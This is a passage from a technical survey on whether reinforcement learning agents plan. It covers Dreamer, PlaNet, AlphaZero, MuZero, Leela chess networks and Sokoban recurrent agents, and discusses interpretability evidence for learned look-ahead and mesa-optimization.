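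The researchers did some of the long-range planning in this test by giving the agent a fixed sequence of 25 tasks, from mining logs to mining diamonds, so it didn't have to work out the order itself.

### Planning before each action

PlaNet, the agent that Hafner and colleagues built in 2018, has a world model similar to DreamerV3's but no actor or critic. Before each action, it estimates the current state and searches for a good sequence of future actions. It samples many candidate sequences, runs the model forward on each and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times, evaluating thousands of sequences in all. As in model predictive control, it takes only the first action of the plan before it searches again.

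PlaNet meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it searches through action sequences for one that scores high on its reward model. However, its programmers wrote the search, so training did not produce the optimizer. Across six simulated control tasks, PlaNet took a similar amount of computation time to A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a world model, but needed on average 200 times less interaction with the environment.

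Other agents have both a learned policy and a planner. One is TD-MPC2, which Hafner and colleagues describe as combining a policy network with classical planning. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, names TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 as the two leading world-model approaches. On 20 simulated robot tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 when the agents received measurements of the robot's body, and outperformed it when they received only images. The two agents also learn different world models, so this result doesn't show that planning before each action is useless. EfficientZero, which searches while it acts, did better than DreamerV3 on a benchmark that allows only two hours of Atari play, but EfficientZero used different game settings.

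### When planning ahead beats planning on the spot

Comparing the two kinds of planner is cleaner when both use the same model. Alver and Precup first did this for simple "classical" versions that store their values in tables. Their decision-time planner uses the model to simulate taking each available action and then following an existing policy, and it picks the action with the best result. Their background planner improves its policy until the policy can't be improved any further in the model.

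The background planner's policy is therefore at least as good as the decision-time planner's according to the model. It also does at least as well in the real environment if the model ranks the two policies correctly. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the decision-time planner does at least as well, because it has moved less from its starting policy. These are Alver and Precup's first two propositions, and two more cover planners that learn separate models. The decision-time planner cannot do worse than the background planner if the best policy under the background planner's model is the worst possible in the real environment, and it cannot do better if that policy is optimal there.

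The propositions follow almost directly from the definitions, but they identify the risk in planning thoroughly ahead of time. The more completely a planner optimizes against a model, the more its success depends on that model. Alver and Precup tested this in a small grid world with ten models, which placed the goal at positions ranging from badly wrong to correct. The decision-time planner did better with the misleading models, and the background planner did better with the good ones. When both planners started with misleading models and corrected them through experience, the decision-time planner led at first, but the background planner later overtook it. Moving the goal after 25 episodes produced the same pattern.

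The results were different for modern versions with neural networks. The decision-time planner searched a few steps ahead and then relied on values it had learned from real experience. The background planner could update its values from real experience, imagined experience or both. In several small navigation tasks, imagined experience slowed the background planner's learning, and sometimes kept it from reaching optimal performance when it had no other data. The decision-time planner performed only slightly worse when it looked further ahead with an imperfect model. It also did much better on test tasks that looked different from the training tasks, because it could still improve its choices during the test, while the background planner would have needed more interaction with those tasks to improve.

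DreamerV3 suggests that imagined experience is not always a problem, since its actor learns entirely from imagined trajectories. Decision-time planning can also fail. Zhao found that most planning agents that use a generative model to propose their own targets accept those targets without evaluating them, even when they are impossible to reach. Teaching the agents to reject impossible targets significantly improved their performance.

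### The procedure and the policy it returns

Alver and Precup define planning as a function that takes a model and a policy and returns a better policy. DreamerV3 fits this definition directly. The model is the learned world model, the policy is the current actor, and the function is training on imagined trajectories. The planner is therefore the training procedure, and the improved actor is its output.

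Smith and Wellman (2023) use much the same definition in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, which counts as planning any method of using a world model to create a new policy or make an existing one better. In one experiment, they trained a policy for an apple-picking game on imagined experience for 10,000 updates, and then on real experience alone. They called this policy "the planner", although by their definition the planning was the procedure that trained it.

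The definition allows a policy to plan. A policy, in this formalism, is a mapping from states to actions, and the mapping does not specify how a system computes the action. PlaNet and a Dreamer actor could in principle have identical policies, even though PlaNet would run the planning procedure at every step and the actor would evaluate a network that the planning procedure had already adjusted.

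### What a frozen actor does when the world changes

The adaptation test, which changes the effects of actions without retraining the system, should separate these two designs. Suppose researchers freeze a DreamerV3 agent that has learned to find diamonds, and then want wool instead. They could replace the reward predictor with one for wool, but the agent would keep looking for diamonds because its actor doesn't use the reward predictor when choosing actions. An agent built like PlaNet would pursue wool from its next action, provided its model could predict how to get some.

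Now suppose the change is to the controls, so that the command to turn the camera left turns it right. Like the cart's planner, PlaNet would handle the change as soon as somebody corrected its model. Correcting DreamerV3's world model would not update the actor, and could make it perform worse, because the actor was trained on states produced by the old model.

A frozen actor could pass the test if its training had covered the change. If the controls had been reversed in some training episodes, the memory h could record which way the camera had just moved, and the actor could have learned to respond. Dreamer 4 handles changes of task more simply, through an input that specifies one of 20 tasks. An operator can switch it from mining coal to crafting sticks without retraining, much as the cart's formula could take an input for whether the wires were swapped.

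Further training in imagination can restore what the frozen DreamerV3 actor has lost. If only the reward has changed, the model still predicts the effects of actions correctly. Researchers could train a new reward predictor and then retrain the actor on imagined trajectories, possibly without any new play if the recorded experience includes enough sheep. If the controls have changed, the agent first has to gather new experience so that the world model can learn their effects. Until it does, the actor will keep learning from imagined trajectories that use the old controls. Alver and Precup expected this problem for modern background planners, and in their experiments those planners did adapt more slowly than decision-time planners after a change of task.

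Whether Dreamer adapts therefore depends on whether the name refers to the whole learning agent or only to its trained actor. Google Research's *Introducing Dreamer* describes three processes that can run in parallel: learning the world model, learning behavior from its predictions, and acting to collect experience. An agent that keeps all three running can adapt after a delay, as Dyna does. A frozen actor only acts, and does not learn from the experience it collects.

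### Learning when to plan

An agent can also keep both a reactive policy and a planner, and choose between them while acting. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a "meta-policy" that makes this choice. Their reactive policy was a group of four networks trained to copy a planner's actions on only half of the tasks. The planner was a standard search algorithm with an accurate model, and could plan to a short, medium or long depth.

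Every action took one unit of time, and planning took half a unit for each step of the plan. The meta-policy received the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty based on the outputs of the four networks. It also received these values for the last few decisions, but it did not receive direct observations of the environment.

The returns below are the negative of the time spent planning and acting, so numbers closer to zero are better. For each task, the fixed planner uses the best of the three depths.

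| Environment | Learned switching | Always reacting | Best fixed planner | Share of choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20% |

Switching beat every fixed strategy, though only narrowly in two of the environments. Always reacting did badly because half the tasks were unfamiliar to the reactive policy. When Labiosa and Hanna penalized planning more heavily, the meta-policy planned less often but kept the same mix of planning depths. They concluded that it had learned when to plan but not how far ahead.

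Such a system plans only some of its actions, so it can be a planner at one step and not at the next. It also might not pass the adaptation test. The uncertainty measure detects situations that look unfamiliar, but a familiar room looks the same when the controls are reversed. The meta-policy might respond to the agent's lack of progress toward its goal, as it seemed to when the navigation policy got stuck on objects. But switching to the planner would help only if the planner's model included the reversal, and in these experiments the model was always accurate.

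In a further experiment on three of the environments, the reactive policy kept learning while the meta-policy trained. The meta-policy called the planner in unfamiliar situations, and the reactive policy learned from the planner's actions. As the reactive policy improved, the meta-policy called the planner less often, until the system was fully reactive. By then, training had stored the results of planning in the reactive policy's parameters, as Dreamer's training does with imagined trajectories, but the system still had the planner. Labiosa and Hanna did not test whether the meta-policy would return to planning if the reactive policy got worse.

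## Chess and Go networks trained on the results of search

In Labiosa and Hanna's last experiment, a reactive policy learned from a planner until the system no longer used the planner. DeepMind had already applied a related idea to board games. Its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both combine a neural network with a hand-coded search, and training adjusts the network toward the moves the search chooses. Researchers can then run the network with or without the search and compare the results.

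### Learning from a tree search

The network takes a board position as input and has two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head predicts the result of the game. The search is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The value head estimates how good this position is, and the search adds the estimate to a running average for every move on the path.

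At each position in the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √n / (1 + m)

Here Q is the move's average estimate so far, p is its probability according to the policy head, m is the number of simulations that have chosen it, and n is the number that have chosen any move from this position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Moves with a high p get simulations early, but the second term shrinks as m grows, so later simulations go mostly to moves that have led to good positions.

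Suppose the policy head gives three legal moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The search runs 800 simulations and chooses these moves 80, 640 and 80 times, because the second move wins a piece a few turns later. The policy head is then trained to match the shares of the simulations, 10, 80 and 10 percent. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes this procedure for Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's method. Training reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ π log p, where π is a move's share of the simulations and p is the network's probability for that move. In the example, the cross-entropy starts at 1.19 and would be 0.64 if the network matched the target exactly. The value head's target is the final result of the game.

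The next games use the updated network, so the search begins with better suggestions and produces better targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes search and training as improving each other in this way. The procedure fits Alver and Precup's definition of planning, with the rules of the game as the model.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to one. Still, the network alone came close to AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Training on the results of planning was enough to make a strong player, and planning before each move made it far stronger.

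### Search in learning and search in acting

Go might be an unusual case, and AlphaGo Zero's programmers also gave it a perfect model. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), has to learn its model, which turns observations into an internal state and predicts the next internal state, the reward, a policy and a value for each action. MCTS then runs on these predictions. Unlike Dreamer's world model, MuZero's does not learn to reconstruct observations.

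MuZero uses search to provide targets for the policy, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions during evaluation. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses by switching them on and off. They tested the resulting variants on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scored each variant on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100 percent.

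A variant that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and acted without search, had a median score of 46.7 percent. Using deep search to compute the targets raised this to 68.5 percent. Using it instead to choose actions during training raised the score to 66.7 percent, because good actions take the agent to situations worth learning about. Using deep search for both raised the score further. Search during evaluation then gave only a small boost on most tasks. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

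Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning is most useful for learning. However, many of their tasks require little precise calculation, and in Go, which requires a great deal, search still helped after training. Even in Go, searching only two steps ahead during training worked well.

Search improves on the network's play, and training depends on that same improvement. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that, in the Atari game Ms. Pacman, MuZero with search played better than its network alone throughout training. If the search returned only the network's probabilities, the training target would equal the network's output, and the policy head would have nothing to learn.

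Planning during use may also depend heavily on what the network learned in training. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model can become less accurate the more a policy differs from those that collected its training data. In Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, search without the policy head did much worse with the learned model than with the true one. The policy head seems to keep the search among actions whose consequences the model can predict. This may help explain why Hamrick and colleagues found that planning could make up for small changes in the environment if the model was good enough, but did not produce strong generalization by itself.

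AlphaZero should do better on the adaptation test, at least when the rules change. If a chess tournament counted stalemate as a win for the player who forces it, a programmer could edit the rules that the search uses, and AlphaZero would then play for any stalemate within the search's reach. But its value head would still rate positions that lead to more distant stalemates as draws, so it would miss many chances until it had more training. The policy head alone has no input for the rules, so it would play as before.

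### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives names to these two ways of producing a move. In direct optimization, a system computes a solution for the situation in front of it, as MCTS does. In amortized optimization, a system learns from a dataset of problems and solutions, then maps each new problem straight to an answer, as the policy head does. AlphaGo combines the two, because the learned policy gives the search its starting point and the learned value estimates replace the parts of the tree that the search doesn't reach.

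Amortized optimization is a broader category than training-time planning. It includes image classifiers, which learn a mapping from images to labels that were produced without planning, and policies learned by trial and error. Calling a policy amortized therefore does not show that a planner was involved.

According to Millidge, with unlimited computing power a direct optimizer would find the best solution, while an amortized optimizer would find the best prediction of the solutions in its dataset, with any flaws they have. A network trained to copy a chess engine limited to 50 milliseconds of search would learn to play like that engine, including its mistakes. AlphaZero's training avoids this fixed limit because each round of games adds targets from a search that uses the latest network.

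The way a network was trained does not determine how it computes its answers, though. Millidge pointed out that for some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem directly. Amortized training could then produce a direct optimizer inside the network, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. He thought this would be difficult in current networks, because their computation has a fixed length and they have no loops or support for branching. He also noted that a system could spread an optimization over several runs of the network if each run could pass information to the next, but a chess network that receives only the current position cannot get information from earlier runs.

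### Where to spend the optimization

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the x that gives each situation the most bits, so their formula, (P − f(x))/N + x, can also be used to work out when training should produce a system that searches. As before, P is the training budget, N is the number of situations, and f(x) is the part of the budget needed to produce a system that can apply x bits at run time.

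Suppose that P = 1,000 and f(x) = 50x. Since f(x) can't exceed P, x is at most 20. The table shows the number of bits each situation receives.

| Number of situations | No search (x = 0) | Some search (x = 10) | Maximum search (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Each extra bit of search uses up 50 bits that training could have spread over all N situations, at 50/N bits each. Extra search is therefore better than extra training if N is greater than 50. The best choice is no search with 10 situations and the maximum amount with 100. P doesn't affect this threshold and only sets the limit on x.

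The result is all or nothing because each bit of search is equally hard to find. If the first bits were easy to find and later ones increasingly hard, training would favor a mixture. Suppose finding x bits of search took f(x) = 2.5x² bits. Finding 20 bits would still take 1,000, but the best x for N situations would be N/5, up to a maximum of 20. With 50 situations, a system with 10 bits of search would get 15 + 10 = 25 bits for each, while a system at either extreme would get 20.

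It is hard to say what N is for chess. There are vastly more positions than any program could meet in training, but the formula assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy, and many chess positions call for similar moves. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. They also point out that good play in chess, shogi and Go follows a single general strategy, search guided by heuristics. A training process that favors compact programs might therefore find it.

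AlphaZero's programmers supplied the search themselves, so training did not have to spend optimization power finding one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in a search reduces the benefit of learning one. But AlphaZero's policy head has a lower training loss when it predicts the search's results more accurately, so if some internal look-ahead improves these predictions, training will still favor it.

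In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied the computing power used in training and the amount of search used in play. At the same playing strength, ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less search compute, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

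Whether this trade reduces total compute depends on how much the agent will play. If training uses T compute and all the searching the agent will ever do uses U, then ten times more training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of U, which reduces the total if U is more than about 9.6 times T. Longer training therefore makes sense for an agent that will play millions of games, but an agent that will play only a few is better off searching.

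Jones had expected compute in use to be much cheaper than compute in training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. He settled on an explanation close to the role of N in the formula, which is that a search has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize over the whole distribution of positions. Hex has very simple rules, so the exchange rate could well differ in other games.

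### A chess network that copies Stockfish

Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well unaided. In 2024, two groups published results relevant to this guess.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put as much of a chess engine's skill as possible into a network. They had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, with 50 milliseconds for each move. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute. They trained transformers, the type of network that language models use, to predict the scores. Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure is known as distillation.

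The largest transformer has 270 million parameters, or one for every 57 scores, and it plays well in positions it has never encountered, which arise in nearly every game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore ruled out memorization as an explanation. In fast games against humans on Lichess, the transformer had a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. The researchers also held a tournament between engines and gave each a set of 10,000 chess puzzles.

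| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

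The transformer finished 412 points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, or odds of about ten to one against it. Leela was 566 points weaker when it used only its policy head. Both networks are strong without a tree search, but much weaker than engines that search. The engines differ in their training and in how much of a game's history they receive, so comparisons between rows are rough.

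None of the players that Ruoss and colleagues list as searchless uses a tree search, but some of them compare moves. A value head rates positions, so the program has to try each move and rate the position that follows. This is planning one move deep, as in a program that uses an endgame tablebase. The program around the transformer runs it once for every legal move, without giving it the resulting position, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Only a policy head chooses a move in a single run. Whether the transformer is reactive therefore depends partly on whether a predicted chance of winning counts as a predicted result.

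The transformer seems to depend on familiar kinds of positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order but move as usual. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the transformer's play drops closer to amateur level in this variant. A search could work out what the pieces can do from their new squares without new training, although its heuristics might fit the positions less well.

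### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

A network's playing strength does not reveal how it chooses its moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used its policy head without any search. The network learned from the search results of an earlier Leela network. It is a transformer with separate internal values, or activations, for each of the 64 squares.

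The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. They discarded those that a smaller network could solve, since these might not require look-ahead, and those that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. Leela receives only the starting position. If it computes that the rook will go to h4, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

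To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that a different move was best. They then used a technique called activation patching. They ran the network on the changed position, copied its activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original position, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. Patching the square where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

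They also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. Removing that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. They then trained a small model to predict the player's next move from the activations. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when it used activations from a Leela network with random parameters.

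These results show that information about a future move affects the current one, at least in difficult puzzles. They are not enough to show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, a comparison that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles where the network rated two moves about equally. Patching the square where the player's second move would land in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. What would happen later in one line therefore affected the choice between the two. Cruz also found much weaker traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth.

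Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down a newer Leela network into small, mostly interpretable components called features. They identified the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's two most probable moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7 percent on average, and by 1.6 percent when the network strongly favored one move. They interpret this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves. But this network computes each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, so the two sets would likely differ somewhat even if the network relied on simple heuristics.

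A reply on LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argued that the network might only have learned to recognize patterns that span several moves. One such pattern might be a knight that can reach g6, a rook that can reach h4, and a king with no escape. Patching h4 would disrupt recognition of this pattern just as it would disrupt a calculation. Cruz also accepts that his methods cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

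The network's mistakes offer some evidence for the sceptics. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a higher probability, 35.8 percent, to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a White pawn that played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 percent. A program that tried each move and checked for checkmate would have found the winning move in both positions.

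Sandmann and colleagues found many more mistakes of this kind in the network that Jenner's group had studied. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The evidence for look-ahead was similar to that in solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. A small model could predict the player's next move from the network's activations with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

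Late layers appear to push the network toward safe moves and away from sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in the opposite direction, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. When they ran the search that produces training targets on these puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its simulations, so the training target did not cause the errors. The network had learned a preference that works in ordinary games, and these unusual positions probably never came up in its training.

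This makes it hard to classify the network as an optimizer. In 97 percent of these puzzles, its own value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. A system that searched for the highest-value move and played it would have chosen differently. The network seems to do some look-ahead, but the results compete with other influences on the final move. Hubinger and colleagues' guess was partly right. A strong chess network did learn to look ahead, but these studies have not found a tree search inside it.

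The amount of such computation may also vary with how the network is used. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied a network with fixed parameters playing at different skill levels. At higher levels, more of the computation took place in deeper layers. The paper compares this with human players, who plan further ahead as they become more expert, but the shift could have other causes.

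### Whether training favors an inner search

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a general reason to doubt that networks like these search. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training favors simple solutions and that a search is a compact way to represent a complicated policy. Vendrov replied that a short program can take a very long time to run. Programmers often prefer short programs because they are easier to write, but gradient descent trains a network with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. Any computation the network uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for a better direct judgment.

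A Leela search with 400 simulations runs the network hundreds of times and uses earlier results to decide what to examine next. The policy head has only one run through 15 layers, so it can't reproduce that search step by step. Any search it performs must be much smaller or work differently. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a penalty on running time would favor working things out in training.

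Vendrov allowed for exceptions. A network might learn to search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes, where heuristics would save it little work. It might also learn other forms of goal-directed behavior that don't involve comparing candidates, like a thermostat's response to the difference between the current temperature and the target.

Commenters on the post objected to the choice between pure search and no search, since a network could learn many heuristics and use them to search efficiently among a few good options. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum, but said he wouldn't call a process very search-like if heuristics mostly determined the answer and the process improved it in only a few steps. Another commenter defined search as any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution, and pointed out that people solve hard problems without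 listing many possible answers. Vendrov thought this definition too broad, since it would include methods that calculate the answer directly. It would also count the cart's programmer as searching, though the programmer found the best push by rearranging an equation.

The disagreement was sharpest over AlphaZero's policy network. One commenter said that it definitely performs search, and probably more clearly than any other system of the time. Vendrov was unsure but expected that it did not. He noted, however, that it learns to imitate the outcome of a search, and so might make similar mistakes in unfamiliar situations. They concluded that they were probably using different definitions of search. Vendrov meant that a system behaves as if it were going through possible solutions, especially in situations unlike those in training.

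The Leela networks do poorly by that standard, because going through the possible moves would have revealed a checkmate in one. Look-ahead that influences the choice between two lines might be enough to meet the commenter's broader standard. The discussion took place before anyone had published these results.

The adaptation test can't settle whether a network of this kind plans, either. Suppose a policy head contains a small search, and the tournament changes the stalemate rule. The search would rely on the old rules, which are stored in the network's parameters, and the network has no input for correcting them. The network would fail the test for the same reason the cart's planner fails with an uncorrected model. Failing shows that the network can't use the change, which could be true of a planner or a set of heuristics.

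Researchers call a chess engine searchless when no code outside the network expands a tree of moves. Such a network could still plan within a single run. Training on search results does not determine whether it does, because the network could match the same targets by looking ahead, by recognizing patterns, or by both, and evidence from Leela suggests both. Showing that a searchless network is reactive would therefore require evidence about its internal computation.

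## Sokoban agents trained without planning that plan when they act

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, so its look-ahead could be a by-product of the planning in its training. Researchers have run a cleaner test by training agents to play the puzzle game Sokoban without a search or a world model. Some of these agents appear to plan before they move.

A Sokoban player pushes boxes around a small grid and onto marked targets. The player can't push two boxes at once and can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box can also block the only corridor to another part of the grid. A push that looks like progress can therefore ruin a level long before the player runs out of moves that seem useful. In general, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially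 with the size of the problem.

### A network that repeats its computation

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 randomly generated levels, each with four boxes and four targets. They used model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from the rewards it receives in actual play. The agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The updates to the network were similar to those for Dreamer's actor, but used real moves instead of imagined ones.

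Their network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the main version, three layers update this memory in turn, each combining a square's numbers with those of its neighbors. The network runs all three layers three times before every move, and each repetition is called a tick. The parameters are the same at every tick, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

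This arrangement allows iterative computation. If the layers learned to extend a path by one square, repeating them would extend it further, and the network could finish the path during later moves. Leela's policy head has no such loop, and Millidge had listed the lack of one among the obstacles to an optimizer inside a network.

The DRC solved 99 percent of test levels, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary convolutional network and 84 percent for an agent designed to simulate possible futures with a learned model. As the number of boxes rose to seven, the DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5 percent. It also solved about 5 percent more of a harder set of levels when it had to stand still for a few steps first. On the hardest set, a nine-layer version solved 80 percent of levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

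Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They didn't want a definition that depends on an agent's inner workings, so they looked for behavior a planner should show: generalizing to new situations, learning from little data and making use of extra time. But a large set of good heuristics might produce the same behavior, so their results don't establish what the network computes.

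### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internal workings of a DRC that solved 97.3 percent of unseen levels. Under their working definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This doesn't require an explicit world model, since a model-free agent has none, but the agent must still predict consequences somehow. The definition also deliberately excludes background planning, so the planning in Dreamer's training wouldn't count as planning by its actor.

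The researchers guessed that the network might store a plan as a map of the board. They tested for two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can work them out until the level is over.

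To find out whether the network represents these concepts, the researchers trained linear probes, small models like those others had used to read Leela's activations. A probe takes the 32 numbers g that one layer stores for a square and computes a score w · g for each of the five values, where each value has its own list w of 32 learned weights. It predicts the value with the highest score. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to solve Sokoban by itself.

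For the four push directions, probes on the second layer had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Probes that received only the contents of the square scored at most 0.31. The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only somewhat better than probes that received the board itself, so the plan seems to be a map of routes instead.

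Applying the probes after every tick shows how the plan forms. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Some routes are later replaced. In one level, the agent first plans to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would block its way to another box and target. Within a few ticks, the agent switches to a longer route that keeps the corridor open. In another level, the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target, although one of them can't reach any other target. A few ticks later, it plans to push the other box to a different target. Bush and colleagues treat such revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but this evidence consists of selected examples.

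The researchers measured the plans' effect on behavior in levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They edited the network's memory while it played. Adding a value's weights w to the stored numbers g raises that value's score by w · w, so they added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights.

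| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded about 30 percent of the time in most conditions, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. The learned weights did much better, and the plan decoded with the probes usually changed to match the new route.

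### When a wall appears

Bush and colleagues also ran something close to the adaptation test, with the parameters frozen. Walls never moved during training. When the researchers added a wall partway through a level to block a planned route, the agent formed a new route in all five examples they give. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

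The agent can see the wall on the board, so the test is whether it can use that information, and it often can. But if the rules changed so that the command to move left moved the agent right, the board would not show this in advance. The agent might notice after its first move, but its training gave it no reason to learn how to respond. It would probably fail for the same reason as the cart's planner with an uncorrected model.

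The network also forms plans in levels that don't contain the agent. The routes still link boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the plan disappears after many steps, and nobody has explained why.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC with similar probes. The probes predicted the direction of box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also tested interventions on difficult standard levels, where editing the planned direction of a box changed the push to match in 49 percent of attempts on average. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

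They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs points. Most of these circles start in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed, and the plan improves faster during them than during comparable steps. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to delay moves it can't take back until its plan is ready.

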